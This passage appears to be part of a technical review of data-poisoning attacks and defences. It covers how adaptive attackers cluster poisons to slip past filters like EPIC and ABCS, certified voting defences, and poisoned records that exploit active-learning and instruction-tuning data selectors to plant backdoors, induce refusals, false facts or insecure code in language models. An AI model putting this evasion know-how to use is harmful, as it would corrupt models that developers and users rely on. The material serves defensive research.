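An example's loss, SVD and k-NN scores can change a lot when a few other examples are added near it, so the attacker puts the poisons close together. If six poisons lie at the same point, each has five neighbours at distance zero, and all six pass the k-NN filter, however far they are from the clean data. A tight group also tends to have a low loss, because a model that fits one poison in the group fits the rest.

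The class averages are harder to move. Even if all the poisons went into one of two equal classes, they would make up only 5.7% of it and shift its average by 5.7% of their distance from the clean average. But this stability also helps the attacker, who can calculate the filter's limit in advance and search for the most damaging poisons within it. Calculating the limit once, on clean data, worked almost as well as updating it to account for the poisons.

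Koh and colleagues prove that an attacker can crowd the poisons together without making them less damaging. Their theorem covers logistic regression and the linear classifiers in these tests. It assumes that the region the filter accepts for each class is fixed and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). An attacker who can produce a model with some number of poisons can then produce the same model by placing that number at just two points, one for each class, although the theorem allows fractional copies. Deleting duplicates helps little, because the attacker can add a small amount of random noise to make the copies differ while keeping them close together.

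Regularisation penalises large weights, which limits the influence of any single example. Koh and colleagues found that strengthening it as a defence can make the attack more damaging, because the model becomes less able to fit the small group of poisons.

Their attacker had unusual advantages. It knew the test data as well as the clean training data, and it could place poisons anywhere the filter and the data format allowed. A poisoned e-mail was only a list of word counts, which might not correspond to any readable message. An attacker using clean-label images has much less freedom. But the filters failed for a more general reason. They work well against accidental anomalies, which arise independently, whereas an attacker can coordinate the poisons.

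### What makes a test fair

A test with ready-made poisons can make almost any change to the training procedure look like a defence. The attacker prepares the poisons on a stand-in network, and if the victim trains differently, the gradients from the stand-in are wrong for the victim's network. Geiping and colleagues point out that changing the learning rate, the optimiser or the data augmentation would also have this effect. The best attack they found on the adversarial poisoning defence was to train the stand-in with the same defence and settings, then make the poisons on it.

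Knowing the defence does not guarantee a strong attack. Geiping and colleagues also tried running the defence while optimising the poisons, but this made the optimisation too difficult and weakened the attack. A tester who tried only this version would have overestimated the defence. A fair test therefore needs several attacks aimed at the defence's main assumption, and the important result is the highest success rate among them. That rate is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

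Researchers who study attacks on the inputs of finished models have followed this principle for years. Geiping and colleagues wrote in 2021 that research on poisoning had applied it less rigorously.

### Could poisons avoid isolation?

Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows about EPIC, but they tested it on datasets published by the designers of existing attacks, or on new poisons made with the same attacks. They say that for an adaptive attack to succeed, its effective poisons must form clusters in gradient space. In the earlier example with ten gradients, two poisons at almost the same point both survived.

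They consider two ways an attacker could meet this condition. The first is to make poisons whose gradients stay similar throughout training, but they argue that this would require too much computation to be practical and might weaken the attack. The second is to look for base pictures that lead to clustered poisons. They say that simply choosing similar pictures would not work because the loss is too irregular, and they leave a better search to future work. They report no experiment with either approach. The later comparisons with EPIC described above also used existing attacks, such as Gradient Matching and Bullseye Polytope.

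The argument that these defences are hard to evade is more convincing for training from scratch than for transfer learning. When the victim trains a whole network, the gradients depend on random starting weights that the attacker cannot predict, so two poisons whose gradients match on the attacker's stand-in network may have different gradients on the victim's. In transfer learning, two poisons with the same label and the same features have identical output gradients throughout training, and an attacker who knows the frozen network can check for such a match before training begins. EPIC stopped nearly all the transfer-learning attacks that Yang and colleagues tried, so the poisons in those attacks evidently did not match this closely.

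Clustering also need not weaken an attack much. In the earlier example of 40 poisons, each gradient had a cosine of 0.3 with the target's, and their average had a cosine of 0.89. If the 40 poisons formed 20 identical pairs, their average would be the same as that of 20 unrelated poisons:

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2+(1-0.3^2)/20}}\approx 0.81$$

The angle to the target's gradient would grow from 27 to 35 degrees. This calculation leaves out the difficulty of finding such pairs with small pixel changes. That difficulty is EPIC's real protection, and experiments are needed to measure how much it helps.

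### Five ways to attack a defence based on entropy

Zhao and Wressnegger tested ABCS, their coreset defence, against attackers who know how it works. Since ABCS keeps the pictures with the highest cumulative entropy, the attacker tries to make the network less certain about the poisons or slower to learn them. They tried five strategies on CIFAR-10:

1. Put the trigger on the 5% of pictures that have the highest cumulative entropy for a clean network.
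2. Take all the poisons from a single class.
3. Release only the most informative half of the dataset, with poisons in it, so that the defender has fewer easy clean pictures to discard.
4. Use four triggers and assign them to the poisons at random, so that the network sees each one less often.
5. Give some of the poisons random labels, which makes the trigger a less reliable sign of the attacker's label.

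ABCS defended well against the second, third and fourth strategies. When 500 poisons all came from one class, the backdoor worked less than 5% of the time on average. In the tests with half the dataset, the four triggers worked between 1.07% and 4.40% of the time, although ABCS reduced accuracy by 1.2 to 1.9 points. When the attacker mixed four triggers, none of them worked more than 2.06% of the time.

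The other two strategies were more successful. The table shows the share of triggered pictures that received the attacker's label without ABCS and then with it:

| Backdoor | Trigger | Ordinary poisons, with ABCS | Hardest pictures | 10% random labels | 50% random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | coloured square | 1.00% | 99.94% → 1.31% | 99.26% → 3.36% | 73.24% → 16.63% |
| Blend | faint second picture | 0.77% | 92.19% → 1.80% | 94.98% → 2.36% | 64.68% → 9.74% |
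| IAB | different for each picture | 1.22% | 99.55% → 3.58% | 98.76% → 5.74% | 71.25% → 30.03% |
| WaNet | slight warping | 0.89% | 79.06% → 6.44% | 90.47% → 3.29% | 78.56% → 8.69% |
| ISSBA | invisible, different for each picture | 1.22% | 98.01% → 1.27% | 94.08% → 1.37% | 65.94% → 18.65% |
| Low Frequency | pattern without fine detail | 3.04% | 92.60% → 8.20% | 97.00% → 8.93% | 71.36% → 23.99% |
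| Adaptive Blend | faint second picture, partly hidden | 5.71% | 99.98% → 11.69% | 65.61% → 13.94% | 33.14% → 15.69% |

Poisoning the hardest pictures weakens some attacks. On an undefended network, WaNet worked on 79% of triggered pictures instead of at least 95%, because the backdoor was also harder to learn. Adaptive Blend still worked almost every time without a defence, and its success rate against ABCS doubled.

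Zhao and Wressnegger also tried a more elaborate way of choosing which pictures to poison. They poisoned half the data, trained a network, restored the poisons with the lowest cumulative entropy to their clean versions, and repeated this until 5% of the data remained poisoned. After ten rounds, WaNet worked 96% of the time without a defence. Against ABCS it worked only 2.35% of the time, compared with 6.44% with the simple method. The pictures chosen this way suited the backdoor better but did not make the poisons harder to filter.

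Across the seven backdoors, average success against ABCS rose from 2.0% with ordinary poisons to 5.6% when 10% of the poisons had random labels and 17.6% when 50% did. IAB reached 30%. Zhao and Wressnegger describe random labels as a trade-off for the attacker, because every backdoor became less reliable on an undefended network when half the poisons had them. But that loss doesn't matter to an attacker who knows that the victim uses ABCS.

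ABCS still made every one of these attacks much less successful than it was without a defence. But its designers ran all the tests, and they tried the strategies one at a time. Combining them might make an attack more successful, or it might make the backdoor too hard for any network to learn.

### Hiding among clean features

Adaptive Blend is an adaptive attack on defences that assume poisons and clean pictures have separable features. Zhao and Wressnegger take it from a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues about that assumption. Each poison shows only a random part of a faint trigger, so the poisons have less in common with one another, which should bring their features closer to those of clean pictures. At test time, the attacker uses the trigger at greater strength.

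A smaller separation between poisons and clean pictures can greatly weaken a filter such as spectral signatures. In the earlier example, where poisons made up 5% of a class and lay ten standard deviations away, the variance along the line between the groups was 5.75 times the variance in other directions. At two standard deviations, it would be 1.19 times. Ordinary differences between clean pictures could easily hide so small a difference in variance.

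Adaptive Blend's success rates varied a lot between defences and between datasets:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-backdoor learning | 62.35% | 0.22% |
| DBD | 6.06% | 80.29% |
| CBD | 60.36% | 91.03% |
| V&B | 96.03% | 98.55% |
| Harvey | 75.42% | 96.66% |
| ABCS | 5.71% | 7.94% |

DBD stopped most of the attack on CIFAR-10 but failed on the traffic signs, while anti-backdoor learning failed on CIFAR-10 and stopped most of the attack on the traffic signs. Testing on only one dataset would have given the wrong impression of either defence. Another defence, ASD, starts with ten pictures per class that the defender knows to be clean, but this helped only partly, and Adaptive Blend still worked against it 34.84% of the time on CIFAR-10.

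### Defences that keep every picture

Adversarial poisoning and Friendly Noise do not filter the training data, so an adaptive attacker has to make poisons that still work under the changed training procedure. Geiping and colleagues adapted their attacks to adversarial poisoning where possible. For transfer learning and fine-tuning, they also pretrained the network with the defence and gave the attacker its exact parameters.

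When adversarial poisoning used pretend poisons made by Gradient Matching, it reduced MetaPoison's success rate from 69.5% to 10% in training from scratch, and Bullseye Polytope's from 80% to 8.33% in fine-tuning. The standard errors imply that these reduced rates each represent one success, in 10 and 12 trials respectively, so the true rates could be as high as about 39% and 34%. In transfer learning, Feature Collision never succeeded in 20 trials, and the success rate of a hidden-trigger backdoor fell from 55.59% to 3.32%.

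Plots of the network's features suggest why the adapted attacks did poorly. On an undefended network, Bullseye Polytope's poisons clustered around the target and drew it into their class. On the defended network, they no longer clustered there. The network assigned the target's true class to any poison that came close, as if the poison had a wrong label. Geiping and colleagues think this may make the defence hard to bypass even with better adaptive attacks.

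Liu and colleagues concede that an attacker may be able to account for the optimised noise in Friendly Noise. They report that this noise transfers between network architectures, so the attacker could estimate it on a different network from the victim's. They argue that the random noise provides the protection, because the attacker would have to consider a prohibitively large number of noise combinations.

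The strength of the noise is a better reason for confidence in the defence than the number of combinations. An attacker does not need to consider every combination, only to make poisons that work on average, and a random sample is often enough to estimate an average. Gradient Matching already handles random cropping and flipping this way. With independent samples, the error in the estimated average gradient shrinks with the square root of their number, so 100 samples give a tenth of the error of one. But an accurate estimate does not guarantee that effective poisons exist. If the noise is strong compared with the attacker's alterations, perhaps no small alteration works well on average. Geiping and colleagues also had difficulty optimising poisons under a randomised defence, which suggests that the attack would be hard in practice.

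### When the attacker doesn't know the defence

Some defences fail even against an attacker who does not know which one the victim uses. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. Their attacker knows the training data and the model, but prepares the poisons for a model without a defence. The attack balances damage to the model against the risk of detection.

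Less conspicuous poisons do less harm individually, so the attacker needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to supply that many when the data come from sensors. Devices from the same supplier often have the same weakness, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise many more with little extra effort.

These poisons got past the existing defences, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an unprotected one. One of the defences, TRIM, repeatedly trains the model on the examples with the lowest loss, much like the trimmed-loss training described earlier. Most of the defences also require the defender to know what share of the data is poisoned, and in practice defenders usually don't know this.

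A filter can do harm by discarding clean examples. If 20 of 100 training examples are poisons and the filter removes 20 clean ones, the poisons' share of the data rises from 20% to 25%, and the model has fewer clean examples to learn from.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence, BayesClean, which rejects examples based partly on how uncertain the model is about each prediction. They report that it improves on earlier defences when the attack is stealthy and there are many poisons. Their attacker did not adapt to any particular defence, so the results do not show the worst case for BayesClean or the older methods.

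### Random poisons and the worst case

An attacker can also gain a lot by choosing among poison sets, without redesigning the attack. In the language-model experiments, success rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisons the researchers drew. Tests of image defences usually start from random base pictures and report an average over 20 to 100 poison sets. A real attacker can make many sets, train a defended network on each and use the one that works best.

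Suppose that 1% of poison sets beat a defence. A test of 20 random sets has an 82% chance ($0.99^{20}$) of including none of them, and would then measure a success rate of zero. An attacker who tries 300 sets has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works.

A 40-epoch run of EPIC with a 20% medoid share took 19 minutes, so 300 runs would take about four days on one graphics processor, plus the time to make the poisons. The chosen set may still fail on the victim's network, which starts from different random weights, so a careful attacker would retest the best sets several times.

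An attacker can do this search without understanding why a defence works, as long as they can run it. A tester can do the same search and report the best set, but the result still depends on how many sets the tester tries and which attack produces them.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A guarantee against every possible poison would avoid this problem. Geiping and colleagues describe a method by Levine and Feizi that provides one. The defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and has the models vote on every input.

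The guarantee holds only if a fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example, so that adding a poison doesn't move any other example. Training must also be deterministic, so that the same part always produces the same model. An inserted poison can then affect only one model.

Suppose there are 250 models, and for a particular picture 150 vote "frog", 70 vote "airplane" and 30 vote for other classes. In the worst case, each poison changes a vote from "frog" to "airplane", which reduces the lead by two. After $m$ poisons, "frog" still wins if

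$$150-m\ >\ 70+m$$

which is true for $m$ up to 39. With 40 poisons, the vote could be tied at 110 to 110. The other classes have at most 30 votes each, so they would need even more poisons to win.

In general, if the leading class has $n_1$ votes and the second has $n_2$, the result withstands

$$m=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

inserted poisons, where $t$ is 1 if a tie goes to the second class and 0 if it goes to the leading one.

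An attacker who alters an existing example in effect removes it and inserts another. The new version may belong to a different part, so each alteration can affect two models. The same vote therefore withstands only 19 altered examples. This limit applies to most of the image attacks in earlier sections, because they alter pictures already in the training set.

The defender sees only the votes of models that may already have been trained on poisons, but the guarantee also applies to removing poisons. If the observed vote is 150 to 70 and the attacker inserted at most 39 poisons, the winner would have been the same without them.

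The guarantee holds whatever the poisons look like, however large the alterations are and whether or not the labels are correct. It holds even if the attacker knows the defence and the exact division of the data, and has searched for the best possible poisons. But it applies to one input at a time, and it means only that poisoning has not changed the result, which may still be wrong. Researchers therefore measure *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the models classify correctly with a lead large enough to withstand a given number of poisons.

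### What the guarantee costs

More models make larger leads possible, but each model learns from less data. If a defender divided CIFAR-10 among 250 models, each would train on about 200 pictures, or 20 per class. One pass through all the parts covers the same 50,000 pictures as one ordinary epoch, so training would not take 250 times as long. But the defender would have to store 250 networks and run all of them for every prediction.

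The certified numbers of poisons are also small. Inserting 39 poisons would add only 0.08% to the CIFAR-10 training set. If ties count as failures, even a unanimous vote of 250 models withstands at most 124 poisons, or 0.25% of the training set. To withstand 500 inserted poisons, the leading class would have to be at least 1,001 votes ahead, and with that many models, each would have fewer than 50 pictures to learn from. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, note that a defence may tolerate poisons amounting to only 0.1% of the dataset or less, citing both experiments and theory.

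For large language models, the method is even less practical. To withstand the 250 poisoned documents that were enough for a backdoor in pretraining, a developer would need at least 501 separate models, each trained on about 0.2% of the text. Voting also works best with a few fixed answers to count, and two models rarely write the same paragraph.

### Limiting an attack by time

Wang and Feizi avoid the limit on the number of poisons by dividing the data by date. In their method, *temporal aggregation*, the defender trains a new model for each period, such as a month, on data from the last $n$ periods. The latest $k$ models then vote. An attack that lasts $\tau$ periods can affect only the models that use data from that time:

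$$\text{affected models}\ \le\ \tau+n-1$$

The number of poisons the attacker inserts during those periods doesn't matter, because the guarantee already assumes that every affected model votes as the attacker wants.

Suppose 25 models each train on one month of data, and 17 vote for the leading category and five for the second. If an attacker controls five of the models that voted for the leading category and switches their votes to the second, the leading category still wins by 12 to 10. The result therefore withstands a five-month attack. If each model trained on two months of data, a four-month attack could affect five models, so the result would withstand only a four-month attack.

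Wang and Feizi test defences of this kind on 191,939 news headlines from 71 months, an average of 2,703 a month. The guarantee in the first case would hold even if the attacker had replaced all of the roughly 13,500 headlines from those five months.

The method only works if the attacker can't backdate examples. A publication date recorded by a website may be reliable enough, although an attacker might be able to block a clean example and upload it again later. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who spreads poisons over several months. In the same example, it covers thousands of poisons in a single month, but not one poison in each of six consecutive months.

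Short periods also leave gaps in each model's training data. Most categories in the headline dataset appear in only some months, so a model trained on a single month may have no training examples from the category of the headline it has to classify.

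## Can an attacker exploit the selection step itself?

Many selection methods pick out good examples rather than filter out bad ones, because labelling or training on the whole pool would cost too much. If an attacker can make poisons look useful, such a method may select them.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 pictures contains 50 poisons (0.5%), and a developer chooses 100 pictures. A random batch contains half a poison on average, and about 60% of such batches contain none. If a selector finds 40 of the 50 poisons, they make up 40% of the batch, which is 80 times their share of the pool. This ratio is the *enrichment*:

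$$E=\frac{\text{poison share of the selection}}{\text{poison share of the pool}}=\frac{S_p}{b}$$

Here $S_p$ is the share of the poisons that the selector keeps, and $b$ is the share of the whole pool that it keeps. In the example, $E = S_p/b = 0.8/0.01 = 80$. If $E$ is below 1, selection dilutes the poison.

Since $S_p$ cannot exceed 1, $E$ cannot exceed $1/b$. Selecting 1% of a pool can therefore raise the poison share up to a hundredfold, and selecting 15% can raise it up to 6.7-fold. ABCS, the defence based on cumulative entropy, keeps about 55% of CIFAR-10, so it could raise the share at most about 1.8-fold. Selection never adds poisons, since training on the whole pool would include all 50, but each poison it keeps has more weight in the smaller training set.

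### Poisons that look uncertain

In *active learning*, a model ranks unlabelled examples by how uncertain it is about them, and people label only the most uncertain ones. The model trains on these and ranks the rest again. *Adversarial Learning* (2017) discusses an earlier attack that added one highly uncertain example in each round. Mixing the usual selection rule with a second rule made the model choose the attacker's examples less often, with little loss of accuracy.

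In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same weakness to plant clean-label backdoors. In their CIFAR-10 test, a trained ResNet-18 had to adapt to blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted pictures that it misclassified. In each of ten rounds, the model selected 1% of the pool and received correct labels for those pictures. The attacker knew the model's parameters before the first round and could alter 0.5% of the pool, but not change any labels.

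The attacker starts with pictures from the target class that already have high entropy. For each one, a search program tries many slightly altered versions, adds the trigger and keeps the version the model is most uncertain about, repeating this up to 15 times. The search matters much more than the choice of starting pictures. In the first round, the model chose 5.8% of the poisons made without the search and 80.8% of those made with 15 repetitions.

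Zhi and colleagues call this figure the *poisoned selection rate*. It is the share of all the poisons that the model has selected so far, which is $S_p$ in the formula above, and not the poison share of the batch. These are the results for a trigger combined with adversarial noise:

| How the model chose pictures | Poisons selected in round 1 | Poisons selected by round 10 | Final attack success |
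|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.2% | 11.6% | 10.8% |
| Smallest gap between the top two classes | 25.6% | 31.3% | 13.7% |
| Highest entropy | 80.8% | 81.0% | 25.0% |
| Lowest confidence in the top class | 88.6% | 88.8% | 26.5% |

The pool came from the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, so a 0.5% poisoning rate means 50 poisons. With selection by entropy, about 40 of the first 100 pictures selected were poisons, as in the opening example. The later rounds added almost none, and by the end poisons made up about 4% of the 1,000 selected pictures. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the first round of training changed the model enough to make it less uncertain about the remaining poisons.

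The backdoor was much weaker than one would expect from the selection rate. With random selection, its success rate was 10.8%, which probably means that there was no working backdoor, because about a tenth of the test pictures belong to the target class anyway. Selection by entropy therefore raised the success rate by about 14 percentage points. When the researchers forced the model to take every poison in the first round, the backdoor succeeded 55.1% of the time. Either the fifth of the poisons that entropy selection missed were important, or the changes that made pictures look uncertain also made them less effective as poisons.

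A wave-like pattern laid over the whole picture worked better as a trigger. Selection by entropy picked 89.4% of these poisons in the first round, and the attack's final success rate was 43.7%, compared with 16.4% for random choice and 46.0% for forced selection. The highest success rates in the study, about 94%, came from a set of house-number photographs with 1% poisons. Random choice gave 84.4% on that set, so attacking the selection step added little.

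The attacker needs access to the exact model. When Zhi and colleagues used the poisons on a model with a different architecture or different random starting weights, both the selection rate and the attack's success fell to about the level of random choice. They suggest that developers could randomise or combine selection rules, but did not test this.

### Why high entropy can also mark clean pictures

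ABCS also keeps pictures with high cumulative entropy, yet it removes most poisons. Adaptive Blend was the hardest of the eight standard backdoors for ABCS, and even its enrichment on CIFAR-10 was only 0.11. In earlier tests with the Blend backdoor, Zhao and Wressnegger found that selecting pictures by ordinary entropy also kept the poison share below 5%, although less reliably.

The main reason is that by the time ABCS ranks the pictures, its network has usually learned the trigger and become certain about the poisons, while an active learning model ranks pictures before it has trained on them. That model hasn't yet linked the trigger to a label, so the attacker can control how uncertain it is about a poison.

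The two methods also score pictures with different models. The active-learning attacker has a copy of the model that will rank the pictures. ABCS trains its own network from random weights that the attacker cannot predict, and adds up entropy over 40 epochs as that network changes. Zhi and colleagues' poisons failed on models with other starting weights, which suggests that the same search would not work well against ABCS.

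Zhao and Wressnegger did not try an adaptive attack that optimises the poisons' pixels for high entropy. But when they gave some poisons random labels, Blend poisons often had higher average entropy than clean pictures during the first 30 epochs, which shows that the network can stay uncertain about poisons during training. ABCS relies on poisons having lower entropy than clean pictures, but it still stopped most of these attacks. A pool with only 50 clean-label poisons might also be harder for ABCS than the 2,500 poisons in most of its tests, because the network would learn the trigger more slowly.

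### Harmful text with high scores

Developers who fine-tune language models often collect more prompts and responses than they want to use. A selector scores each record's utility, and the developer trains on the highest-scoring records. Some records may come from outside suppliers.

*Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studies a supplier who exploits these scores. The supplier cannot change the selector, the clean data or the training, and cannot see which records the developer selects. But the supplier can score several versions of a harmful record with a copy of the selector, then submit the highest-scoring version that still contains the harmful content.

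*T-SHIRT* (2025) found that IFD, a selector that scores records by difficulty, could score a record differently after small changes in wording that preserved its meaning. A high score sometimes reflected superficial features instead of quality.

Ren and colleagues tested content that made models refuse harmless requests, repeat false facts or write insecure code. In the tests below, the developer kept the top 15% of the pool, so the highest possible enrichment was 6.67. DEITA and AlpaGasus select data by quality.

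| Harm | Selector | Enrichment | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | IFD | 6.07 | refusals rose from 0% to 94% |
| Refusing harmless requests | DEITA | 0.93 | refusals rose from 0% to 1% |
| False facts | DEITA | 3.64 | score on a truthfulness test fell by 7.2 points |
| False facts | AlpaGasus | 0.20 | score on the same test fell by 0.3 points |
| Insecure code | DEITA | 6.67 | insecure answers rose from 0% to 56.7% |
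| Insecure code | IFD | 0 | no model trained |

For insecure code, DEITA selected all 93 poisons in a pool of 1,488 records, and they made up 42% of the 223 training records. IFD selected none of them but failed worst on refusals. LESS, which scores records by their estimated influence on training, also concentrated the refusal poisons (5.18) but diluted the false facts (0.09). A developer therefore cannot solve the problem by finding one safe selector. General ability scores hardly changed in the attacked models, so routine tests of ability would not reveal the attack.

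Choosing the best-scoring versions greatly increased enrichment. Before the supplier did this, the refusal poisons had an enrichment of only 1.21 with IFD. Larger scoring models also made IFD select more poison. For false facts, with the top 5% of the pool selected, they raised enrichment from 2.84 to 7.04. With the largest scoring model and a poison share of 0.5%, as in the opening example, enrichment was 12.81, so poisons made up 6.4% of the training data.

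The selector does its damage by increasing the share of poisons in the training data, and there is no sign that it picks unusually strong ones. In one test, Ren and colleagues trained a model on 625 clean records and 200 false-fact poisons that IFD chose from a pool of 500. They then replaced those poisons with 200 drawn at random from the same pool. The truthfulness score fell by 5.5 points in both cases, though they trained each version only once.

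The average fall was 3.4 points for models trained on the entire pool of 5,500 records, which included all 500 poisons, and 6.2 points for models trained on the selection, which included only 200. Selection removed most of the poisons but raised their share of the data from 9% to 24%. The 3.4-point fall is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect, and the comparison between the two falls is also uncertain because each average comes from three training runs.

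A developer can check a selector before training by adding known poisons to a clean pool and counting how many score above the usual cut-off. At least 59.6% scored above it in the three combinations of selector and harm where selection concentrated the poison, compared with at most 0.8% in the three where selection diluted it. Six combinations are not many, and the check covers only the kind of poison that the developer thought to include.

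### Checking suppliers and combining selectors

Ren and colleagues' defence, CONCERT, needs no examples of known poisons. It first tests whether the selector chooses one supplier's records more often than chance would explain. If a supplier provides $n$ of the $N$ records in the pool and the selector keeps $k$, the supplier should have about $kn/N$ records in the selection. The test calculates the exact probability of a count at least as high as the observed one:

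$$p=\sum_{j\ge x}\frac{\binom{n}{j}\binom{N-n}{k-j}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

where $x$ is the supplier's actual number of selected records. If one supplier had provided all 93 insecure-code poisons, the expected number would be about 14. DEITA selected all 93, so the probability is practically zero.

A low probability is a reason to review a supplier's records, but it does not prove bad intent, because a supplier of excellent data would also stand out. The test becomes much less reliable when the attacker uses several suppliers. With six suppliers, the more sensitive version of the test detected the attack 48% of the time for false facts and 34% for insecure code, while the stricter version detected it 29% and 17% of the time. A small supplier whose records were all selected would still stand out, so spreading the poisons probably works best when each supplier also provides ordinary data.

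CONCERT then combines the developer's selector with a partner, following these steps:

1. Rank all records with each available selector.
2. Choose as partner the selector whose ranking agrees least with that of the developer's selector.
3. Give each record the worse of its two ranks.
4. Keep the same number of records as before, starting with the best of these combined ranks.

For example, a poison in the top 2% of one ranking but the top 70% of the other has a combined rank of 70%. A clean record in the top 20% of one and the top 25% of the other has a combined rank of 25%, so it ranks ahead of the poison. Averaging the ranks gives weaker protection, because a very good rank can make up for a poor one. In the insecure-code test, an averaging rule let in seven poisons, while CONCERT let in none.

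For false facts, CONCERT reduced enrichment from 3.59 to 0.67, which lowered the poison share of the training data from about a third to 6%. Truthfulness fell 75% less, though this figure comes from one training run per condition. In three runs on insecure code, the defended models gave no insecure answers to 90 prompts each. CONCERT also kept 96% and 90% of the clean records that the original selector valued highly in the two tests, compared with 51% and 60% when the developer switched to the partner.

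The extra scoring was quick for this pool of 5,500 false-fact records. The partner took 0.97 hours on one high-end processor, compared with 0.07 hours for DEITA. Larger pools take longer, and comparing several possible partners means running each one.

The defence guarantees that every selected record ranks above a cut-off in both rankings, but the cut-off can be loose. If the two rankings were unrelated, selecting 15% of the records would mean accepting any record in the top 39% of both, since 0.39² is about 0.15. CONCERT looks for rankings that disagree, which makes the cut-off looser. A poison that ranks fairly high in both could therefore be selected even if the original selector would have rejected it.

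The defense also depends on finding a partner selector that ranks the poisons poorly. For false facts, CONCERT chose AlpaGasus from three candidates, and AlpaGasus happened to resist that attack. IFD, another candidate, concentrated false facts about as much as DEITA did. For insecure code, IFD was the only candidate, so that test does not show whether the rule for choosing a partner works. Two selectors with low agreement over the whole pool may still agree about a particular attack.

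Ren and colleagues also tested a supplier who knew both selectors and chose the versions with the best combined ranks. The supplier got no insecure-code poisons into the selection, even with 32 versions of each record to choose from. Enrichment for false facts rose from 0.44 to 0.56, compared with 1.64 for the original selector alone on the same pool. But the supplier could only choose among versions from a fixed text generator, and Ren and colleagues did not test one who writes new records to score well with both selectors.
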